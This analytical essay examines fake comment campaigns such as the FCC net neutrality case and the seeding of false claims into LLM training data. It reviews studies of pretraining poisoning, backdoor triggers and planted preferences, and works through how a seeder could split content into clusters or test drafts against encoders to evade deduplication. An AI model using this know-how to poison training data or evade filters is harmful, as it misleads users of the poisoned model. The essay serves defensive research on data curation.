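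Four years later, the New York Attorney General published the results of an investigation that could look beyond the text. As Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports, it found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake:

| Origin | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
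| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Kao was right to suspect that there were millions of fake comments for repeal. But he had also written that no other suspicious campaign was as large and as deliberately disguised as the 1.3 million. The Californian's comments opposed repeal, and there were about six times as many of them. In 2017, an FCC spokesman had told Inverse that the most suspicious activity came from supporters of the rules, and pointed to more than 7.5 million copies of one letter, which were probably the Californian's comments. Judged by their text alone, they looked like an unusually successful letter-writing campaign.

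The industry group spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The companies it paid were supposed to find people who agreed to sign. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that one advertising firm instead copied the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from a data breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Another company used a text-generation program to write more than a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. These may be the comments that Kao found.

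### Five signals and the cases that break them

An investigator with only the texts and their dates can look for five signs of manufacture: publication at the same time, shared errors, a shared structure, a narrow range of wording, and no dissent. Several innocent kinds of agreement also show most of these signs. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Case | Same time | Shared errors | Shared structure | Narrow wording | No dissent |
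|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter signed by real people | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News agency story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quoted scripture | No | Within one translation | Yes | Yes | Only in the quotations |
| A small movement's talking points | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly |
| Many people using one AI writing tool | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A careful seeder | No | No | Sometimes | No | As the seeder chooses |

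The careful seeder shows fewer of the five signs than almost anyone else, and a filter that added up the signs would flag the news agency first. Antonakaki and Ioannidis concluded from their Telegram and Reddit data that no single sign is enough, but combining signs doesn't help if the seeder can avoid all of them.

Many of the duplicate comments to the FCC were form letters from what Kao, quoted by Fortune (2017), called "legitimate public mailing campaigns", in which a group supplies the text and real people send it. Timing can't distinguish these from fraud, because a group that collects signatures for a month and uploads them together will also submit thousands of comments in one second. Small personal additions are a better sign that somebody read the letter, but no longer a strong one, because a language model can add a made-up personal detail to every copy.

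One reporter writes a news agency story and hundreds of papers print it, errors included. Together, the copies count as roughly one piece of evidence for what happened, plus a little because editors chose to run the story. Agency stories usually carry a credit, which makes them fairly easy to set aside. Rewritten versions that drop the credit are harder to set aside because they can look like separate reporting.

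People have quoted the same verses of scripture for centuries, and nobody hides the source. The copies add no evidence about whether a verse is true, but they are good evidence that many people value it. A developer can recognise these texts from a list, so they don't need a statistical test.

A Quartz reporter noticed that the templated comments for repeal used the phrase "light-touch", which the FCC's chairman had favoured since taking office. A shared phrase like this shows a connection, but not who took it from whom or whether the person repeating it was sincere. Even when the agreement is real, counting texts can overstate how many people hold a view. If 200 members of a movement publish 50 posts each, they produce 10,000 texts. Treating all of those texts as one source would understate the number. Arriving at 200 requires information about who wrote what.

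**AI writing tools.** This case is becoming more common, and it damages the signals most. The image prompts that Ma and colleagues filtered and the machine-written documents that Kazdan and colleagues measured both contained many texts with similar meanings. A model wrote those texts on its own, so the effect is probably smaller when people only have a chatbot polish their drafts.

Suppose 1,000 Varn residents each ask the same chatbot to write a complaint about the closed bridge. Their letters could share an opening, an order of arguments and a distinctive phrase. They could also share an error, if the chatbot gave them all the same wrong date for the closure. The shared error would reveal a common source, as the copy-detection method predicts, but that source would be the chatbot, and each resident would still have decided separately to complain.

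The opinion might also have come from the chatbot. If residents ask why the bridge closed and get the answer "bribery" from a model trained on the seeded articles, they may publish the accusation in good faith. The claim would then have a single origin even though 1,000 people sincerely believed it.

Details that a tool has no access to, such as how long a particular detour takes on school mornings, are the best evidence in a document that a person was involved. A seeder can use a language model to make up similar details, so somebody has to check a few of them against a map or a timetable.

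A lack of dissent can also suggest manufactured agreement, but only if the investigator looks at everything on the topic. If 2% of honest writers on a subject express some doubt, a set of 500 independent texts would contain no doubt only about one time in 24,000. But claim-level clustering puts denials in a separate group, so a cluster of accusations will contain no dissent whoever wrote it. For a bridge that hardly anyone has written about, there may be no other texts to check, and the seeder can always add a few invented sceptics.

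### What the text cannot decide

Some cases cannot be decided even with perfect clustering. A form letter reads the same whether the person named at the bottom agreed to sign it or a company took the name from a data breach, so telling the two apart requires a record of consent. One seeder using a chatbot a thousand times can produce the same set of texts as a thousand people using it once each. An investigator also cannot tell from an article whether its author believed it or was paid for it.

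It is also often unclear which source copied the other. Dong and colleagues point out that a single snapshot doesn't show this, so they infer it by comparing accuracy. A source is probably the copier if its accuracy on the facts it shares with the other source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest of its facts. Most pages in a crawl contain too few checkable facts for this comparison.

Outside evidence can settle some of these cases. The New York investigators had internal documents from the industry campaign. A developer won't have those, but could check who registered a group of sites, whether they share a server or an advertising account, and whether the named journalists exist. If a text has a real name attached, someone can ask that person whether they took part. If 100 people drawn at random from a campaign all confirm that they did, the share of fakes is very likely below 3%.

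Each of these checks takes human time, so a developer could run them on perhaps a few hundred clusters out of millions. They also work badly on anonymous text. The Varn seeder's forum answers have only usernames, and if the seeder registered each site separately and paid to keep the registrations private, there may be no public information connecting the sites.

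## Does collapsing a cluster limit what the seeder gains?

A developer who can't tell whether a cluster is a campaign or a common opinion can still limit how much it counts in training by keeping only a few of its texts or giving them all less weight. The seeder's influence will probably fall by much less than the dose does. Judging by an experiment that measured a planted preference at several doses, removing 60% of the Varn articles would barely reduce their effect, and removing 95% would reduce it by a little under half. If hardly anyone else has written about a subject, the seeder can still have nearly all the text on it after a 95% cut.

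### Rules for weighting a cluster

A weighting rule sets how much a cluster of *n* texts counts in total. The main options are:

- **Keep one.** The cluster counts as one text, whatever its size.
- **Cap at *k*.** The cluster counts as *n* texts, up to a maximum of *k*.
- **Weight by *n*^*a*,** with *a* between 0 and 1. Setting *a* to 0 gives the same total as keeping one text, and setting it to 1 leaves the cluster at full weight.

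With *a* = 0.5, 10,000 articles count as much as 100. A developer could apply this rule by giving each article a 1% chance of entering the training data, which would keep more of the cluster's variety than a single text does. Weighting a cluster by the effective sample size that Kazdan and colleagues derived would work like a soft cap, which would be about 10 texts in the earlier Varn example.

All these rules apply only to the articles that the method finds. If there are *N* seeded articles, recall is *R*, and the rule gives a cluster of *n* texts a weight of *w*(*n*), the remaining dose is

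**dose = *N*(1 − *R*) + *w*(*NR*)**

The table applies this to the 10,000 Varn articles. In the last column, the articles the method finds fall into 300 equal clusters instead of one.

| Rule | One cluster, perfect recall | One cluster, 95% recall | 300 clusters, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one | 1 | 501 | 800 |
| Cap at 10 | 10 | 510 | 3,500 |
| Weight by *n*^0.5 | 100 | 597 | 2,188 |

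With a single cluster and 95% recall, the 500 articles that the method missed make up most of the remaining dose, so the choice of rule makes little difference. A developer who keeps one text per cluster needs recall above about 97.5% to get below 250 articles, a number that matters in the poisoning experiments described below.

If the articles form 300 clusters and the developer keeps one text per cluster, 300 articles remain even with perfect recall. Clusters can split because the encoder separates local news from travel advice, or because each group of articles names a different sum or inspector. When *n* articles are split into *m* equal clusters, their total remaining weight is *m*^(1−*a*) × *n*^*a*. A seeder therefore gains more by writing many small clusters when the rule reduces the weight of large ones more strongly. Splitting one cluster into 300 multiplies the remaining weight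 by 300 if the developer keeps one text per cluster, but only by about 17 if *a* is 0.5.

A developer may still want strong compression for other reasons. In CuraWeb, Li and colleagues found clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplicate rates as high as 99.96%. Under the square-root rule, a cluster of 300,000 documents would keep a weight of about 548. Because such large clusters exist, the Varn cluster would not stand out by its size.

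### The 250-document result

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to their training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

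The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution.

A developer therefore can't count on a large training set to weaken an attack. Kazdan and colleagues note that the first Llama model trained on about 1 trillion tokens and the Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion. The Varn articles' share of the larger set would be 40 times smaller, but they would lose little of their effect if it depends on the number of documents rather than on their share.

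In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But when they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them. The researchers think the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. If so, scattering helps a seeder, because 501 surviving articles spread through a huge corpus would fall into almost as many different batches.

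The 250-document result does not establish a threshold for planting a false belief. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no clean text taught the model to continue it differently. The Varn accusation uses ordinary words and may have to compete with honest reports. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

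The 501 articles that remain at 95% recall show how uncertain the comparison is. There are twice as many of them as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, but they contain slightly fewer tokens in total, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. They are far fewer than the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues normally used to implant a false claim.

### When dilution strengthens a backdoor

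Removing seeded documents and diluting them with clean text both reduce their share, but can have different effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where dilution made poisoned data more effective. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones, written for other users without the instruction, gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

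They attribute this to the contrast that clean examples provide. If every list comes with the name Michael, the model can't separate the effect of the name from that of the task. It can learn from lists for other users that only the name matters.

Collapsing copies removes seeded texts instead of adding clean ones, so this doesn't mean that collapsing could backfire in the same way. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, they used archaic bird names to teach a model a 19th-century persona. Cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total amount of data the same reduced the share of answers with the persona from 77.3% to 7.7%.

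Mixing in unrelated text seems to weaken the effect of training on documents that support a false claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 such documents. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated web text, made the models' internal activations less biased towards the claim. However, a model could keep asserting a claim even after these internal traces had weakened.

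### Planted preferences

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether beliefs planted in pretraining survive the later stages of training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. To plant the beliefs, they wrote dialogues that always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They then trained the models on example answers and on human preferences between answers, as developers do to make a chatbot.

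The models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did. The largest, for example, generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But 0.1% is a large dose. If the 100 comparisons shared the 100 million poisoned tokens equally, each had about 1 million, equivalent to 1,400 Varn articles. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for a gibberish attack, which worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1% and persisted even at 0.001%.

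Graf and colleagues later tested smaller doses of planted preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and added short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the seeded brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

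In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a dose of 0.1% of tokens raised this rate by 19.0 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. A dose of 0.01% raised it by 18.7 points, so the first tenfold cut made almost no difference. A dose of 0.001% raised it by 11.2 points. In the smallest model, the same three doses raised the rate by 18.6, 9.5 and 3.0 points, so the effect appears to depend much more steeply on dose.

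The results are more consistent with each other when arranged by the number of seeded tokens than by their share of the training data. The counts below assume 40 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Graf and colleagues used.

| Seeded tokens | Model size and dose | Shift towards the seeded brand |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million, 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 260 million, 0.001% | 6.5 points |
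| 260,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 1.04 million | 260 million, 0.01% | 15.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion, 0.1% | 19.0 points |

The other seven combinations of size and dose fit this curve to within about four points. The effect grows by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in seeded tokens, up to roughly 2.6 million, and then levels off. The larger models probably seemed insensitive to dose because they trained on more text, so the same percentage gave them more seeded tokens. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of seeded text matters more than its share of the corpus.

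### What the curve implies for the Varn articles

The 10,000 Varn articles contain 7 million tokens, which puts them on the flat part of the curve. The table shows where on the curve they would fall after a filter keeps one text from a single cluster. The recall figures of 59% and 82% come from the fact-check search and the plagiarism test in earlier sections, which measured somewhat different tasks.

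| Recall | Articles left | Tokens left | Shift at a similar dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 7 million | 19 to 20 points |
| 59% | 4,101 | 2.9 million | About 18 points |
| 82% | 1,801 | 1.3 million | About 16 points |
| 95% | 501 | 350,000 | About 11 points |
| 99% | 101 | 71,000 | About 5 points |

Most of the benefit of filtering comes from the last few percentage points of recall. A filter that deleted four out of five seeded articles would still leave most of the planted preference in place.

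These estimates are rough, partly because preferring one brand over another is a weaker effect than asserting that inspectors took bribes. The seeded passages were also much denser than an article, since each made a claim in about 50 tokens. If each Varn article stated the accusation only once, the 10,000 articles would contain as many claims as about 500,000 tokens of the seeded passages. The unfiltered campaign would then produce a shift of about 11 points, and the 501 surviving articles about 3.

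The flat part of the curve may not apply to a varied campaign either. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 passages throughout each training run, and a model may eventually have nothing more to learn from them. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), on teaching models the contents of documents, reports diminishing returns from synthetic text and suggests that a lack of diversity is the cause. When the researchers made the text more varied and combined it with other synthetic training data, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the same pattern held for the Varn articles, the seeder would lose about 3 points from a 60% cut instead of 1 or 2, which is still a small loss for 6,000 deleted articles.

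### After instruction tuning

Users mostly talk to models that have been further trained on example conversations, which is called instruction tuning. When Graf and colleagues applied it to their 1.3-billion-parameter models, the shifts fell to 2.6 points at a dose of 0.1%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.3 at 0.001%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, differences this small could be chance, so the experiment can't show whether reducing the dose helps after instruction tuning.

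The form of the seeded text also seemed to matter. At the highest dose, labeled question-and-answer passages left a shift of 2.2 points after tuning. The same kind of passage without labels left none, although it had shifted the base model by 18.2 points. The effect of a seeder's forum answers might therefore survive tuning better than that of news articles.

Instruction tuning may not solve the problem, although it removed more of the effect in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters after two stages of such training, though writing the poisoned text as chats may have helped it persist. Neither team tested models as large as those that companies deploy. Instruction tuning may also hide a preference without removing it, in which case the preference could reappear when someone trains the model further or uses it outside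 a chat.

### The share of text on the subject

Even if the total amount of other text hardly matters, text on the same subject might matter a lot, because it teaches the model a different answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested this in *Layer of Truth* (2025) with four Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models further on text about 52 well-known facts, in styles from forum posts to encyclopedia entries, and varied how much of the text gave a false answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

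When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27 to 33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%. Many of the remaining answers were unclear rather than correct.

The next table applies these rates to the Varn Bridge, assuming a filter cuts the seeded articles from 10,000 to 501 and leaves all other text unchanged.

| Other texts on why the bridge closed | Seeded share before | Seeded share after | False answers at the nearest share tested |
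|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 96% | Over 55% |
| 500 | 95% | 50% | 27 to 33% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 9% | 5 to 9% |

The same filter is very useful when there are 5,000 other texts but nearly useless when there are 20. To bring the seeded share below 10% with only 20 other texts, the developer would have to remove all but two of the seeded articles, which would require recall of 99.99%.

The table also assumes that the filter removes no honest text. Suppose the 500 other texts all repeat the ministry's statement about rusted bearings, and the filter finds 95% of those copies too. Then 26 would remain, and the seeded share would still be 95%. Collapsing helps against a seeder only if it removes a larger proportion of the seeded texts than of the texts that disagree with them. With perfect recall, keeping one text from each side would reduce the seeder's 20-to-1 advantage to an even split, and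 the square-root rule would reduce it to about 4.5 to 1.

The experiment was much more concentrated than real pretraining because the models trained only on these facts. They had also learned the correct answers beforehand. A model that has never encountered the Varn Bridge has no correct answer to replace, so its responses might be easier to change. An honest text that mentions the bridge without explaining the closure does little to contradict the accusation, so a developer shouldn't count it among the 20.

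Churina and colleagues also found that models often switched to a false answer abruptly, after a long period of training with little visible effect. An average over many claims can therefore fall smoothly even when the answers on individual claims switch abruptly. Halving the dose of a particular story might change nothing, or it might stop the model from adopting the story.

### No direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested semantic deduplication against a seeded belief. Such a test would require adding reworded articles to a training corpus, collapsing the clusters that an encoder finds, training a model on the remaining text, and asking it about the seeded claim. The estimates above instead combine recall from one group of studies with dose effects from another.

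The nearest result is that deduplication didn't stop the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, but the deduplication compared whole documents, not the meaning of each comment. In their training experiments, they added the seeded passages directly to the data, so no filter could remove them. Zhang and colleagues argue that planted beliefs would pass most filters because they are ordinary English sentences. They didn't test this, and although it is plausible for the quality and toxicity filters they discuss, an encoder that groups similar claims works differently.

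### Does partial removal make seeding too expensive?

Defenders of imperfect filters can reply that partial removal still raises the seeder's costs. Graf and colleagues give the basic formula: if a planted text has a probability *p* of reaching the training data, a seeder who wants *n* texts there must plant *n*/*p*. A filter with recall *R* raises this to

**texts needed = *n* / (*p*(1 − *R*))**

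A filter with 95% recall forces the seeder to plant 20 times as many texts to get the same number through. If about 4% of comments on suitable pages survive the rest of the pipeline, the seeder must plant 6,250 comments to get 250 into the training data without the filter, and 125,000 with it.

A seeder can cheaply write more articles for its own sites. The curve levels off at 2.6 million tokens, or about 3,700 Varn articles. At 95% recall, the seeder would need 74,000 articles to have 3,700 left. A language model could write all 74,000 for about $520, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The Pravda network publishes that many in roughly four days.

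Publishing them is harder. With the same number of articles on each site, the Varn campaign would need several thousand sites instead of several hundred. The seeder has to register and host each site and make it visible to crawlers, and each one gives an investigator another chance to find a connection. The seeder would also run into more spam filters and moderators when posting 125,000 comments than when posting 6,250.

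The formula assumes that recall stays the same as the campaign grows, but it could rise or fall. More articles on one story form a denser cluster, so each has more neighbours through which it could be detected. If the seeder adds only articles that the encoder detects, they don't increase the dose under the keep-one rule. But a seeder can lower recall by checking drafts with a public encoder.

There is some evidence that adapting to filters can be hard. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived the pipeline, and survival did not improve significantly. However, a quality filter scores the whole page, most of which a commenter can't change, whereas the seeder controls all the text that determines how similar two Varn articles are. The seeder's main difficulties would be not knowing which encoder and threshold a developer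 uses, and having to wait months for a new model to find out whether the campaign worked.

A filter may also lead seeders to run more effective campaigns. The easiest way to keep documents from being collapsed is to write many different stories and kinds of documents, and varied documents are also better at getting a model to apply a false claim in indirect tasks. A seeder who had planned 10,000 paraphrases of one article might write 300 distinct stories instead and end up with fewer surviving texts but more influence from each.

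The extra cost should therefore deter a small group with a few dozen sites more than a state-backed network. It also deters seeders more when they want to change what a model says about a well-covered subject. For an obscure bridge, a handful of surviving articles could be enough.

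## What does a model lose about how common views are?

The weighting rules that limit a seeder's influence also reduce the weight of views that thousands of people hold independently. A model learns how common a view is mostly from how often the view appears in the training text. If a developer keeps one text from each cluster, the model can still learn that each view exists, but it loses most of the evidence about which views are common.

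How much this loss matters depends on how well the number of web texts expressing a view matched the number of people who held it. On political questions, the match seems poor. But counting every view once isn't a good estimate of opinion either, because it can make a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one.

### How repetition becomes probability

Suppose 10,000 people have written honestly about the future of the Varn Bridge. In 9,000 of their texts the bridge should be "rebuilt", and in 1,000 it should be "demolished". Given the words "The Varn Bridge should be", a model has to assign a probability to each ending. If it gives "rebuilt" a probability of *q*, its average loss on these texts is

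**loss = −0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*)**

The loss is lowest when 0.9/*q* equals 0.1/(1 − *q*), which happens at *q* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the text.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, models with up to 3 billion parameters gave right and wrong solutions about equal probability. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs of one right and one wrong solution. When 80% were wrong, it did so in 90% of pairs.

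Inconsistent errors had less influence. When each problem had one right solution and four random wrong ones, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 36% of the probability, although that solution made up only 20% of the text. A seeded story is more like the consistent rule, because every article blames the same bribes. Krestnikov used small models and artificial problems and made no claims about commercial models.

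### Frequency and factual recall

The best-known evidence on real web text comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

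Rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the model had already done badly on them.

Collapsing reworded copies would rarely be this destructive. Dante's birthplace, for example, comes up in biographies, travel guides and literary essays, which an encoder wouldn't group as copies. A filter that collapsed individual claims would come closer to the experiment, though it would still leave one statement of each fact.

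Later studies also found that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 2025 study of an OLMo model, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalls it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the references. Reference quality, scored from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in published work on the topic. Model size and the amount of published work together explained 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. However, a topic with more papers also has more separate facts, so the amount of published work does not measure repetition alone.

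*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, the model is more likely to keep its memorised answer if the fact was more frequent in training. If a developer collapsed the text behind a well-established fact, a false web page in the prompt might more easily change the model's answer.

### When sources disagree

Supporters of collapsing can argue that common accounts drown out rarer ones. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%.

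Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each account. Models were more likely to give only one account when the gap between the two counts was larger, which seems to favour collapsing. But the size of each count mattered too:

| One standard deviation more documents for | Associated change |
|---|---|
| The more common account | Complete failures fall by 10.2 percentage points, and answers with only one account rise by 14.2 |
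| The less common account | Answers with both accounts rise by 15.1 points, and answers with only one fall by 15.4 |

Keeping one text for each account would close the gap but also reduce both counts. If these associations are causal, models would then more often fail to recall the fact at all, and losing text for the rarer account would make complete answers less likely. Adding text for the rarer account looks like a better remedy than deleting text for the common one.

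The evidence is only suggestive, because the corpus was a stand-in for the models' real training data. Some models also seem to have learned more than their answers include, since turning on step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points. A complete answer is also not always the most useful one, because Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a documented account can still be a source's error. If nearly every source gives one date and a few give another, a user would want to know that.

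### What happens to a 90/10 split

If each view forms one cluster, weighting each cluster by *n*^*a* changes a 9 to 1 ratio between views into 9^*a* to 1. The table shows the majority view's share of the remaining weight under four rules, for the Varn example and for a much more lopsided case.

| Rule | 9,000 texts against 1,000 | 9,990 texts against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 90% | 99.9% |
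| Weight by *n*^0.5 | 75% | 97% |
| Cap at 100 | 50% | 91% |
| Keep one | 50% | 50% |

The square-root rule preserves the order of views from most to least common but overstates the minority's share. A cap treats any two views above it as equally common, however different their real numbers. Keeping one text per view gives a view held by ten people the same weight as one held by 9,990.

These figures assume that each view forms one cluster, but people can express a view in many ways. Suppose most of the 9,000 supporters of rebuilding signed the same form letter, while the 1,000 opponents wrote about cost, noise, fishing and dozens of other concerns. If the supporters' texts form one cluster and the opponents' form 50, keeping one text per cluster gives the minority 98% of the remaining texts. Each side's share then depends on how varied its arguments were and hardly at all on how many people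 made them.

### When copies are a sign of quality

Removing near-duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots barely improved the models. Penedo and colleagues worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so a page from 2013 was kept only if no newer page resembled it. A model trained on the 2013 pages they kept performed worse than one trained on the pages they removed.

Suppose half of an archive consists of copies of pages that stayed online through 90 snapshots, and the other half consists of pages that appear only once. Keeping one copy of each page reduces the lasting pages' share from half to about 1%. If site owners tend to maintain good pages and abandon bad ones, this lowers the archive's average quality.

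Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They tried several milder ways to deduplicate across snapshots, but none beat deduplicating each snapshot separately.

The extra repeats in FineWeb2, which Penedo and colleagues call rehydration, put some of the repetition back. For each language, the procedure is:

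1. Keep one document from each near-duplicate cluster and record how many documents the cluster had.
2. Run the quality filters and calculate the share of all documents they remove.
3. Calculate the same share for each cluster size.
4. Repeat documents ten times if their cluster size has the lowest removal rate, and use them once if its rate is above the overall one.
5. Set the number of repeats for other cluster sizes by interpolating between one and ten.

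If the overall removal rate is *g*, the lowest rate is *m* and a given cluster size has a rate of *r*, linear interpolation gives

**repeats = 1 + 9 × (*g* − *r*)/(*g* − *m*)**

For example, if the overall rate is 50% and the lowest rate is 30%, a cluster size with a rate of 40% would get 5.5 repeats.

Penedo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Rehydration generally raised benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication had helped little. Penedo and colleagues show these gains only as curves. An earlier scheme by Liping Tang and colleagues repeated the most-copied documents most often, up to ten times. Penedo and colleagues advise against that because they found heavily copied text is usually lower in quality.

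Rehydration uses the number of copies to estimate quality and is not designed to preserve how common a view is. A text with 50,000 copies can end up with the same weight as a text with none. The method also counts only near-duplicates, so 9,000 differently worded letters about the bridge would form 9,000 clusters of one letter each.

Repeating a single text to restore a view's frequency can make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when each document was repeated roughly 100 to 150 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computation.

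In larger models, the damage peaked at fewer repeats. Extending the fitted trend to a model with 7 billion parameters would put the peak at about eight repeats, though that model would be 20 times larger than any tested. If the trend holds, a developer should preserve how common a view is by keeping many different texts that express it instead of repeating a few.

### Does web text track opinion?

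The case for preserving frequencies is weaker if they never matched what people think. Researchers usually test a model's opinions by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this with questions from the Pew Research Center. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers by how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, for the sets to match. If 90% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question and a model says yes half the time, the distance is 0.4.

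*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such work, reports a persistent mismatch between models and the public. It also reports that models often favour an answer because of its position in the list, and that their political answers can become statistically random after researchers correct for this. Some of the measured mismatch may therefore come from the questionnaire format rather than from what a model has learned.

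In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with both public opinion and the training text. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, each with survey answers from at least 1,500 people. For each case, they searched five training corpora by keyword and had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight models about the same cases, 30 times each.

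The models' answers closely followed the leanings of the training text but did not correlate strongly with the survey answers. This suggests the text itself was a poor guide to public opinion. But there were only 32 cases, and only two of the eight models had definitely trained on the corpus the researchers paired them with. The automatic scores also agreed only moderately with human labels (rank correlation of 0.68 on 80 documents).

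*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Some of these datasets serve different purposes because they are for later stages of training. But since the ratio varies almost fourfold, the datasets can't all match the balance of views in the same public.

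One reason for the mismatch is that some people write much more than others. Suppose each of the 1,000 texts for demolishing the Varn Bridge has a different author, but the 9,000 texts for rebuilding it may not:

| Authors of the 9,000 texts | Share of all authors who want to rebuild | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 people, one text each | 90% | Full weight (90%) |
| 3,000 people, three texts each | 75% | Square root (75%) |
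| 1,000 people, nine texts each | 50% | Keep one (50%) |
| 10 people, 900 texts each | 1% | Keep one (50%), but far too high |

Collapsing corrects for prolific authors only by accident. It applies the same correction to all four cases, although the first needs none and the last needs a much larger one. Even a perfect count of authors would leave out everyone who never wrote about the bridge.

### Which proportions should a model learn?

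In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed several ways for a model to reflect a range of views. Under one, distributional pluralism, a model asked the same question many times should give each answer as often as a particular population does. If 90% of residents want to rebuild the bridge, about 90% of the model's answers should favour rebuilding. Under another, Overton pluralism, a single answer should cover all the reasonable views.

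Collapsing harms the first goal much more than the second. A model trained on one text for each view could still list both views if it learned anything from a single text, but it would have no basis for the 90% figure.

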